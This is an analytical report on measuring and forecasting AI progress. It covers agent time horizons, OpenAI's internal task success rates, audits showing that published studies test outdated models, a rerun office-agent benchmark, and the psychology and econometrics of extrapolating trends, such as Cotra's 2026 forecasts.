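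Witkin's conclusion is too strong if it also covers the rate of improvement. Artificial tasks can exaggerate what a model could do in a real job and still show that this year's models are much better than last year's. But researchers need data from real work to tell whether models have improved at the same rate there.

### OpenAI's data from its own research

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

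Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. One of the lowest rates, 25%, was for writing the code that runs finished models for users. This complicates the idea that AI is good at code and bad at everything else. Unlike a self-contained benchmark task, code for a large working system has to fit in with everything around it.

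OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its size, that would mean the agents raised output by about two-thirds. The question was hypothetical, so the answers deserve the same caution as Anthropic's polls. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

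METR's logistic curve can be used to convert OpenAI's success rates into approximate time horizons. The calculation below places each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
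| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. These figures are crude because they are based on only two success rates per month, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of task lengths tested. Still, the pattern is consistent with agents becoming much better at long tasks while continuing to fail at some short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions or broken tools.

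### Naam's argument that benchmarks overstate real work

Naam uses OpenAI's more detailed figures and focuses on 80% success. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, Naam puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. The corresponding figure for Google is about nine minutes. The horizons Naam derives from ECI scores are roughly nine hours (33 times OpenAI's figure) and six hours (41 times Google's). Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

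Part of the gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR's times are for skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and a specialist who already knows it may be much faster. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten. At 50% success, a factor of ten would cover most of the difference, since the 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks is about 12 times the 2.25 hours implied by OpenAI's data. At 80% success, it would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

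The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers who see agents improve are likely to give them harder work, so a two-hour task in October may have been harder than one in March. OpenAI's figures would then understate the improvement. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would be about a year and a half behind the benchmark (about five doublings at 3.6 months each) but would improve just as fast, so Naam's claim about growth matters more than the size of the gap. The claim holds up well at 80% success. It is weaker at 50%, because a doubling time of about five months is not far from METR's 3.6 months, given how rough the calculation is.

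Naam is therefore right that METR's chart doesn't show how long a job AI can reliably do inside a company. But the same data give little support to the idea that progress on real work is slow, because agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled in seven months.

### Two accelerations with different support

The measurements concern two separate changes in the speed of AI progress. The first occurred around 2024, mainly in programming and mathematics. The evidence for it is fairly strong because it appears on both of METR's task sets and on Epoch's index, which is built differently, and because outsiders can test the models involved.

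The second is the further doubling of Anthropic's pace since October 2025, which public data do not clearly confirm. If time horizons had also started growing twice as fast, the 131-day doubling time from January would have fallen to about two months, but METR's November figure is 3.6 months. The two results could both be right, because Anthropic's strongest models are unreleased and a line fitted over several years averages the latest months with slower earlier ones. But the estimate of 1.4 for all developers also suggests a smaller change across the industry.

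How much of this improvement a user notices depends on how much a failed attempt sets them back. A programmer who can test an agent's work in a minute and discard the half that fails has gained a great deal since March, while a manager who needs an agent to be right four times out of five without supervision has gained a few minutes, according to OpenAI's figures.

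## Audits of how old the published evidence on AI is

METR and Epoch AI try to measure the best models soon after their release, but most published research on AI tests weaker ones. In 2026 two teams each audited more than ten thousand papers. Both found that the tested models lagged substantially behind the best ones, and that the lag had grown since 2023.

### The gap between tested models and the frontier

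For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 in which researchers had tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The papers cover medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, plus a large mixed category. They used a language model to sort the papers, mostly from titles and abstracts.

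For each of 12,668 papers with usable data, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the ECI score of the strongest model tested with that of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, or roughly ten months of progress, since the best ECI score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period. In 17% of the papers, researchers had tested the best model available.

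Only 18.4% of papers with a readable full text gave the date of the test. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The result depends heavily on this assumption.

| Assumed date of testing | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication (main estimate) | 10.45 |
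| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Date stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 |

The small gap in the last row may mean that researchers typically run their tests about a year before publication, since the 365-day assumption gives almost the same figure. If so, their models were fairly current when tested, and much of the lag built up during writing and peer review. But papers that state a date are not typical. In medicine 28% do so, compared with 5% in coding, and researchers who record the date may also take more care over which model they test. The audit therefore shows that there is a gap, but not how large it was at the time of testing.

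The figure for the day of publication involves hardly any guesswork, and it applies to someone who reads a paper as soon as it comes out. It is about 15 points, which puts that reader more than a year behind.

Under the main assumption, the gap between the models researchers tested and the frontier widened by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). It also widened under every other assumption. The tested models were improving about two-thirds as fast as the frontier.

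The gap could have widened even if researchers were testing new models as promptly as before, because the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since spring 2024. A constant lag of ten months would have produced a gap of about 7 points at the old rate and 12 or 13 at the new one. Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem.

### Old models, cheaper versions and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor separate the age of the tested model from two other problems. Researchers may test a cheaper model when its developer already sells a stronger one, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. They may also leave out the settings they used, so readers can't tell whether the model could reason at length, search the web or use other tools.

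To measure the effect of using cheaper versions, the audit counted papers whose model had a stronger sibling that was released within 90 days of it and was already available at the time of the test. The median gap between siblings across these 4,014 papers was 12.63 points. This figure is less informative than it looks, partly because it is positive by definition, since a paper counts only if a stronger sibling existed. Also, 2,588 of the papers pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, and the difference between those models is closer to a gap between generations than one between cheap and expensive versions. The audit's release dates for the two models are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which puts the pair outside the window and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

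Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts report whether that mode was on. Every relevant setting is reported in 1.2% of full texts.

To show how much settings could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor start from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Nine successive downgrades, such as removing tools, reduce it to about 10%. The calculation is only illustrative, because they estimated six of the steps from other comparisons and the three measured steps also involve switching to an older model.

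Readers can't allow for any of this if an abstract mentions only "AI". An estimated 52.5% of abstracts in the audit draw conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than about the models tested, and the share has been rising. The estimate is based on a language model's labels, corrected using 231 papers that two people also coded. Using only one person's coding would give 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the person. A general conclusion can be justified, but the audit treats a paper that tested ten leading models the same as one that tested a single cheap model.

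Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers with negative conclusions about AI test older models than papers with positive ones. The models in the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

### The lag in medical research

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured **evaluation lag**, the calendar time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. They collected 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical research. They calculated the lag from the newest model named in the title or abstract, which was possible for about half of the records.

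Mean evaluation lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in spring 2026. Some increase was almost inevitable. ChatGPT was a few months old in early 2023, so studies of it could not have a long lag. The lag for a model family with no new releases also grows by one quarter every quarter, so the average rises even if researchers keep studying the same mix of models.

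Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore compared the actual lag with what it would have been if the mix of model families tested had stayed fixed. As a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of studies initially test a family that has just had its last release, and the rest test a family with a new release every quarter. If the mix stays the same, the mean lag after two years is 60% of eight quarters, or 4.8 quarters. If only 20% of studies still test the discontinued family by then, the mean lag is 1.6 quarters. The difference, 3.2 quarters, is how much researchers reduced the lag by switching to newer models.

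If medical researchers had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023, the lag would have reached 10.92 quarters by spring 2026, compared with the actual 6.08. Judged by the trends over the whole period, switching to newer models offset about 56% of the increase that would otherwise have occurred, but the lag still grew.

Randomised trials, which usually provide the strongest evidence on whether a treatment or tool works, had one of the longest lags. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Only 84 of the 11,628 records were randomised trials, and 58 of those had a measurable lag.

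### Whether slow trials are to blame

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the longer lag in randomised trials to the choice of model rather than to the time it takes to plan, run and publish a trial. They found that 62% of the trials tested a discontinued model family, meaning one with no release since the end of 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving releases, trials had almost the same lag as other studies. The estimated difference was 0.02 quarters, with an interval from half a quarter shorter to half a quarter longer.

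That comparison includes only 22 trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rule out some effect of slow research. A more serious problem is that they credit each study with the newest release of the model family it names. If a trial tested the original GPT-4 in 2023 and appeared two years later, they would count it as having tested the latest GPT-4 version available by then. For families that are still getting releases, this hides most of the delay caused by slow research. Half of the 22 trials name GPT-4.

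Slow research can also make a sensible choice of model look outdated. A team that planned a trial of ChatGPT in spring 2023 chose a current product, but if the trial appeared in 2025, the audit would count it as a study of a discontinued model family. The audit is good evidence that trials describe old models, but it doesn't show whether the researchers chose badly or worked slowly, though both probably contributed.

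### How fast ordinary medical evidence goes out of date

Medical evidence that doesn't involve AI also goes out of date, but usually more slowly. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 systematic reviews, which combine all the trials of a treatment. It looked for new evidence that would change a review's message, such as a result losing statistical significance, an effect changing by at least half, or new information about harm. Half of the reviews lasted at least 5.5 years without such evidence. It appeared within two years for 23% of the reviews, and for 7% it already existed when the review came out.

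Reviews go out of date sooner in fields that publish quickly, where *Systematic online living evidence summaries* puts their median survival at just under three years. Some delay before publication is also normal. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* reports a median of eight months between the last search for studies and publication, across 300 reviews from 2009 to 2011.

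These figures are not directly comparable with evaluation lag. A review of a drug goes out of date when new trials change what doctors know about the same drug. In AI, the product itself can change several times while a study is running, so a study of GPT-3.5 can be out of date even if it is still entirely correct about GPT-3.5.

Neither audit measured how long conclusions about AI remain true, which would require repeating the studies on newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor themselves warn that findings from models behind the frontier are not necessarily wrong.

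Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026 and found only three in which researchers had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor model. At publication, the newest model tested in each study had a median age of 281 days, with medians of 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these numbers don't describe the whole field. A recent publication date doesn't guarantee that the models tested were recent. For example, three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 reported tests of models between 455 and 722 days old.

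### An old test repeated on new models

WorkBench is one of the best examples of a repeated test. It simulates an office with a calendar, an inbox, customer records and a project board. AI agents attempt 690 tasks, such as rescheduling a meeting, and a program checks whether the office's records end up correct. In 2024 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. In 26% it did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person.

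In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) reran their benchmark on 24 models in June 2026. The best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 98% of the tasks and did something harmful in 1.9%. The table shows some of the 2026 results, roughly in order of the models' release.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with harmful actions | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.3% | 38.7% | $0.016 |
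| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.3% | 22.3% | $0.307 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 15.1% | $0.068 |
| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 13.0% | $0.050 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.0% | 18.1% | $0.036 |
| Qwen3.5 | 70.7% | 21.4% | $0.003 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | $0.355 |

Better models account for only part of the rise from 43% to 98%. Styles and Miller had also corrected wrong answers in the scoring key and instructions that contradicted it, and changed how agents call the office's tools. When they ran GPT-4 again, it completed 49% of the old tasks and 57% of the corrected ones. Changes to the test and how they ran it therefore seem to account for about 14 of the 55 percentage points.

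The true improvement may be smaller still, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training. Styles and Miller cannot separate this effect from real progress, so they treat their results as an upper limit. Real offices are also messier, with thousands of old emails and years of calendar entries.

Even so, the failure rate on the corrected tasks fell from 43% for GPT-4 to about 2% for the best model. The 2024 result would have badly misled a manager deciding in 2026 whether to let an agent handle routine office work.

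Whether a claim about AI prices is out of date depends on which price it describes. Qwen3.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, outperformed GPT-4 at about a hundredth of the cost, so a 2024 price for GPT-4-level performance is far out of date. But using the best model cost about as much per task as before, so a budget based on always buying the best would have stayed fairly accurate.

The table also shows that newer models are not always better. GPT-5.1 completed fewer tasks than GPT-4o, which came out about a year and a half earlier. A model's age alone is therefore not enough to tell how far a result is from the frontier.

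### Which old findings still hold

The argument that evidence on AI becomes outdated within two or three years is strongest for claims that AI cannot do something. A failure shows only that a particular model failed with particular settings, and a stronger model may succeed months later, as has happened in mathematics. Evidence that AI can do a task usually stays valid longer, because later models can usually do it too.

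Error rates also go out of date quickly. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares results on questions about fresh news. The best systems' error rate seems to have fallen from roughly 40% in 2022 to a little under 20% in 2024 and about 5% in 2026, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed between tests. Models still varied in 2026, when GPT-5 got about one question in seven wrong, not much better than the best systems of 2024.

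An explanation of how models fail can remain accurate after their scores are out of date. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) describes a test in which the right answer depends on which version of a law applies. All nine models in the main study answered more than 70% of the new-law cases correctly, but fewer than 25% of the old-law cases. The GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, tested later, still did worse on the old-law cases. A lawyer who knew of this weakness in an earlier model would have been right to watch for it in the newer ones.

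*ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes an automated search for models' mistakes, reports that some types of error vanished in newer models while others persisted. The remaining errors were increasingly confined to narrow scientific subjects. A weakness's age alone doesn't show whether it still exists, so researchers have to test for it again.

Advice on writing prompts also ages unevenly. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three model families on 218 programming tasks. Techniques such as adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes made its results worse. The newer Qwen model still benefited a lot from examples. The study itself appeared in August 2026, when GPT-4o was more than two years old, so it can't show whether the advice works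 on current models.

Findings about people and institutions usually change more slowly. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, and people may keep making that kind of mistake after the tools improve. Similarly, a hospital's approval process doesn't speed up when a new model comes out.

But Iacono points out that such findings still depend partly on the model. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* explains that people are more likely to rely on a system that is wrong 5% of the time than on one wrong 30% of the time. A study of how carefully readers checked a chatbot's answers in 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check them now.

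The staleness argument fails for the long data series needed to detect acceleration. A score from 2019 is useless for describing current AI, but it is still an accurate measurement of a 2019 model. A forecaster who threw out everything older than two years in December 2026 would lose the slower growth in ECI scores before spring 2024, and with it the evidence that progress sped up. The faster growth that remained would look like the normal rate.

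### Better reporting and trials that can change models

Better reporting would let readers judge which findings to discount, though it would not make research faster. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test AI models. The items include the exact model version, the date of testing, the reason for choosing a cheaper version, the reasoning mode, the tools available and the number of test runs.

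They want journals to reject without review any paper that doesn't include three of the items: the exact model version, whether the paper's claims concern the best available AI or a particular class of model, and whether the reasoning mode was on. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences.

These three items do not include the date of testing, although most papers omit it and Gringras and Salahshoor therefore had to guess. Their separate, more detailed specification would reject papers that lack the version or the date, and they say they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The date seems worth requiring, since it takes only a few words to state and readers can't reconstruct it later.

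In medicine, CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for trials of AI, already asks for the version of the algorithm. Yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found enough detail to identify the version in only half of the randomised trials that named a model. They looked only at titles and abstracts, so some of the other trials probably give the version in the full text, though many readers see only the abstract.

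Iacono proposes that, after testing a model, researchers report that this particular model achieved a score on a particular date, rather than that "language models" achieve it. When a journal accepts the paper, they would add a note on newer models. If the main conclusion is both important and likely to change, they would also run a small set of cases on a successor, choosing those most able to change the conclusion, such as the hardest ones or those with the most dangerous errors. Iacono has not tested whether these small reruns predict the results of full ones.

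Companies also retire old models, which limits what researchers can repeat. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available by August 17, 2026. Styles and Miller could estimate the effect of their corrections to WorkBench only because they could still run GPT-4. Otherwise, they would have had to compare a new score on the corrected test with an old score on the original. If researchers publish every answer a model gave, others can at least score the answers again after the model is retired.

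Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials treat the model as a replaceable part. A hospital could test a procedure in which a doctor makes a diagnosis, consults an AI system and then reconsiders, and could switch to a better model during the trial. The result would then apply to the procedure rather than to one product, and might still be useful after the original model was no longer available.

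This makes the results less precise if doctors also want to know how well each model works. If a trial switches models halfway through, each model has only half of the patients, so the margin of error for its effect is about 1.4 times as large as it would have been with all of them. Combining the results instead would give the average effect of the two models, and neither may be the one in use by the time of publication.

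Switching models can also introduce new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines how well models judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 was better overall than Llama 3 but gave wrong answers on 6.7% of the items that Llama 3 had judged correctly. In a hospital, a similar change could cause the system to miss a diagnosis that doctors had learned to expect it to catch. Before switching, the trial team could run the new model on past cases and look for errors the old one did not make.

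## Experiments and theory on forecasting when a trend may have changed

A forecaster who keeps the older measurements of AI still has to decide how much weight to give them. Psychologists have studied how people do this intuitively, and econometricians have developed formulas for it. One of Ajeya Cotra's AI forecasts is a good test of both lines of research because she published it in January 2026, revised it seven weeks later and explained the arithmetic behind each number.

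### How people extrapolate exponential growth

**Exponential growth bias** is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Wagenaar and Sagaria gave the classic demonstration in 1975. In one task, people saw a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and guessed its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach about 22,000. In tasks like this, two-thirds of participants often gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Faster growth produced larger errors. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and people who dealt with growing quantities every day did no better. In 1978, Wagenaar and Timmers found that showing people more data points did not help either.

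Levy and Tasoff (2016) tested a representative sample of Americans and paid them for accurate answers. About a third answered as if compound growth added the same amount each year. A simple graph did not reduce this bias.

Lammers, Crusius and Gast found the same bias in March 2020, when Americans thought of the growth in coronavirus cases as roughly linear. Unlike in the 1975 experiments, a warning helped. People who received it gave higher estimates of the spread and were more willing to support social distancing. Schonger and Sele found that people made smaller errors when they read about doubling times instead of daily growth rates, which is a point in favour of METR's practice of reporting doubling times.

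METR's usual chart has a logarithmic axis, which may make it harder to understand. Romano and colleagues (2020) showed Americans a graph of coronavirus deaths and asked in which of two periods more people had died. Of those who saw a linear axis, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw a logarithmic one.

Someone who extended AI time horizons in a straight line would also have badly underestimated them. METR's longest horizon rose from 55 minutes in February 2025 to about five hours in late November. Adding hours at the same pace gives about 11 hours by the end of 2026, while even the slow seven-month doubling time gives 18 hours. This bias is more likely to mislead newspaper readers and legislators than professional forecasters, who use the exponential formula but have difficulty choosing the growth rate.

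### Anchoring on a familiar number

**Anchoring** means starting an estimate from a given number and adjusting too little away from it. In an experiment described by Tversky and Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number was irrelevant to the question. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

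Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little, so they both anchored on their early result and underestimated compounding.

Anchoring has held up well in later research. In 2014 Klein and colleagues retested 13 well-known psychological effects in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people, and anchoring was among the strongest.

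METR's seven-month doubling time is based on six years of data, unlike a number from a random wheel, so an AI forecaster who starts from it may be sensible to stay close to it. Anchoring on it is harmful only if the forecaster adjusts less than the newer evidence warrants, and judging that requires some idea of how strong the evidence is.

### Over-reacting and under-reacting to change

Massey and Wu (2005) ran three experiments on how well people detect a change in a random process. Participants saw a sequence of red and blue balls. The process produced mostly red balls at first, but at any draw it could switch permanently to producing mostly blue. Participants knew the chance of a switch and the mix of colours before and after it. In two experiments they estimated the probability that a switch had happened, and in the other they made predictions.

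The conditions differed in how often the process changed and how clear the signals were. In the most stable one, the chance of a switch was 2% per draw, and in the least stable it was 20%. The noisiest signals came from mixes of 60 to 40, and the clearest from mixes of 90 to 10. Suppose a switch can happen before the first draw, and the first ball is blue. The odds that the process has switched are

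(*q* / (1 − *q*)) × *r*

where *q* is the chance of a switch and *r* is how many times likelier a blue ball is after a switch than before. In the stable, noisy setting, *r* is 1.5 and the probability of a switch is 3%. In the unstable, clear setting, *r* is 9 and the probability is 69%. The same blue ball should mean almost nothing in one setting and a probable change in the other.

Participants' answers differed too little between the settings. They reacted mainly to the balls they saw and neglected the process that had produced them, a tendency Massey and Wu call system neglect. They therefore under-reacted most in unstable settings with clear signals and over-reacted most in stable settings with noisy signals. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) found a similar pattern in a task closer to ordinary forecasting, in which people predicted a product's demand from its past sales.

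AI forecasters do not know the odds of a change, so they cannot be sure which setting they are in. A single model's time horizon is a very noisy signal, and the growth rate seems to have changed only once or twice since 2019, which suggests a fairly stable process. Both conditions make over-reaction to one impressive model more likely. But the evidence for faster growth since 2024 is a much clearer signal, because it comes from many models and two differently built measures. Forecasters could easily have under-reacted to it, even if they over-reacted to a single model within the same few months.

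### What a structural break does to a forecast

A **structural break** is a lasting change in the process behind a data series, such as a new growth rate. To forecast time horizons, a forecaster fits a straight line to their logarithms and extends it. The stretch of past data used for the fit is the **estimation window**. A long window averages out noise, but after a break it mixes the old growth rate with the new one. A short window avoids the old rate but relies on few measurements.

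If there are *n* measurements, spaced *d* years apart, and each is typically off by *s* doublings, the standard error of the estimated growth rate is

*s* / (*d* × √(*n*(*n*² − 1) / 12))

For a reasonably large *n*, doubling the length of the window cuts this error by a factor of almost three, because the extra measurements reduce the effect of noise and the longer time span constrains the slope more tightly.

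The table uses an invented example in which the doubling time fell from seven months to four exactly two years ago, so growth rose from 1.71 to 3 doublings a year. Measurements are taken every three months, and each is typically off by a factor of two. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. All figures are in doublings a year.

| Length of window | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
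|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.00 | 0 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 2 years | 3.00 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2.5 years | 2.84 | −0.16 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 3 years | 2.65 | −0.35 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 4 years | 2.36 | −0.64 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 6 years | 2.06 | −0.94 | 0.11 | 0.95 |

The one-year window is right on average, but its typical error would make a forecast for thirteen months ahead too high or too low by a factor of about 2.6. The six-year window gives a stable answer that is too low by half. If there had been no break, the six-year window would have been by far the best, with a total error of 0.11.

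The best window in the table includes six months of data from before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann proved in 2007 that using some pre-break data can be optimal even for a forecaster who knows exactly when the break happened. The old data add a small bias, but they reduce the error from noise by a larger amount.

In practice, the forecaster doesn't know whether a break occurred, or when. Someone who tries every possible date and picks the one with the largest apparent change will often find a break in pure noise. Andrews (1993) calculated how much stricter the test must be to allow for this search. For a change in one number, such as a growth rate, the usual threshold more than doubles. Recent breaks are especially hard to confirm because few measurements follow them.

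### Choosing, weighting and averaging windows

Pesaran and Timmermann suggest choosing the window length that would have best predicted the latest observations. This method works better when there are hundreds of observations. In AI, only a few models set records each year, so one model's chance result can determine which window is chosen.

Another remedy is to keep all the data but give older measurements less weight. If a measurement's weight halves every year, then in late 2025 a model from late 2019 counts one sixty-fourth as much as a new one. This avoids a sudden cutoff, but the forecaster must still decide how fast the weights fall, which amounts to choosing a window.

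Averaging across windows requires less knowledge. The forecaster fits the trend over several windows, all ending now, and averages the forecasts. Recent data count most because they appear in every window, while the older data in the longer windows limit the effect of a short burst. Pesaran and Pick (2011) showed that, for the models they studied, this gives smaller errors than a single window unless the break is very small. In their test on weekly returns for 20 stock-index futures, it beat some competing methods. Those series are far longer and noisier than METR's, so the result is better evidence for averaging in general than for any particular weighting of AI data.

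Knowledge from outside the time series can also help forecasters judge whether a trend has changed. Epoch AI links the 2024 acceleration to the release of reasoning models, which makes a lasting change more plausible than if the date had come only from searching the data for a break.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. It came out on November 24, 2025, about thirteen months before the end of 2026. The forecast depended heavily on which period of past data was used to estimate the trend.

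| Data behind the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 18 hours |
| From 2024 | 4 months | 48 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 66 hours |

Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The median implies a doubling time of 5.7 months. Reaching 40 hours would take a doubling every 4.3 months, which is slower than growth since 2024, so Cotra gave less than a 20% chance to growth continuing at its recent pace.

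This was unintentional. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains that the forecast started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, and that the faster trends were not properly calculated at the time. Cotra had also counted from January instead of November, which left out more than a month of growth. Over the same twelve months, the rates in the table would have given about 16, 43 and 54 hours.

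Cotra's forecast of 24 hours looks like anchoring, though one forecast isn't enough to prove it. Cotra's rule of thumb gave 20 hours, and Cotra raised that by only four hours despite taking the faster trend seriously. But someone who thought growth would probably slow again could have had good reasons to choose 24.

Averaging trends from different time windows would have raised the forecast. An equally weighted average of the long trend and the trend since 2024 gives about 29 hours, using logarithms to suit exponential growth. Adding the trend for 2025 alone to the average raises it to about 38 hours. Cotra concludes that using only the previous year's data would probably have worked better than using seven years' data.

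But one-year trends are unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. By the end of the year, the figure for 2025 had fallen to about 106 days. Over thirteen months, a 135-day doubling time turns five hours into 38 and a 106-day one turns five hours into 66, so a few months of new models raised the forecast by more than two-thirds.

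### The revision to more than 100 hours

On February 20, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours on March 3 after correcting a mistake in its modeling. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older ones' by less (METR, 2026). Such an error is especially harmful to forecasts based on short windows, because recent models make up most of their data.

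In early March, Cotra guessed that agents' time horizon on software tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, had come out about ten and a half months before the end of the year. Over that period, the horizon would grow to 34 hours if it doubled every seven months, 74 hours if it doubled every four months, and 96 hours if it doubled every three and a half months. Exceeding 100 hours therefore requires the 12-hour estimate to be about right and growth to continue at least as fast as in 2025.

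The 12-hour estimate was too uncertain to support that. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of three and a half months, those limits would grow to 42 hours and more than 500 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra relied more on the 19 longest tasks, of which Opus 4.6 solved four in all six attempts and another ten at least once. Depending on how often the model solved those ten, its average success rate on the long tasks was anywhere from 30% to 65%. The results are therefore not decisive, since a rate of 30% would suggest a time horizon shorter than most of these tasks and a rate of 65% would suggest a longer one.

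Cotra had other evidence that the stated horizon was too low. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions), and had moved a large game to a new platform. These jobs would take people weeks or months, though the agents had unusually precise instructions and their results were imperfect.

Cotra also argued that the horizon could grow faster and faster once it reached several weeks. A large software project consists of many smaller jobs, whereas an hour of debugging can't usefully be split among ten people. If agents can reliably do 80-hour jobs, one agent might divide a year-long project into such jobs and hand them to others. The horizon would then jump from weeks to years without a comparable jump in ability. Cotra expected this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.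 No choice of estimation window could have settled whether the horizon would accelerate in this way, because no model had yet reached tasks of that length.

Extrapolating a trend could also produce a forecast of about 100 hours. Two weeks after the January forecast, METR (2026) released its revised task set. Starting from Opus 4.5, its 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 gives about 120 hours at the end of the year, while the trend since 2019 gives 22 hours. The revised forecast was therefore no more extreme than the fastest trend METR had published, but it used that trend as the central case.

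Other forecasters revised less. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5, partly because of METR's revised trend. If those rates stayed constant, extrapolating from Opus 4.5's horizon would give a horizon of 40 to 50 hours by the end of 2026.

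### Which forecast was closer

In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the longest time horizon among public models was up to 27 hours. The January median of 24 hours was close, and the range of 15 to 40 hours included the November figure. The March guess was too high by almost two doublings. Extending the November estimate six weeks to the end of the year at METR's latest growth rate gives only about 36 hours.

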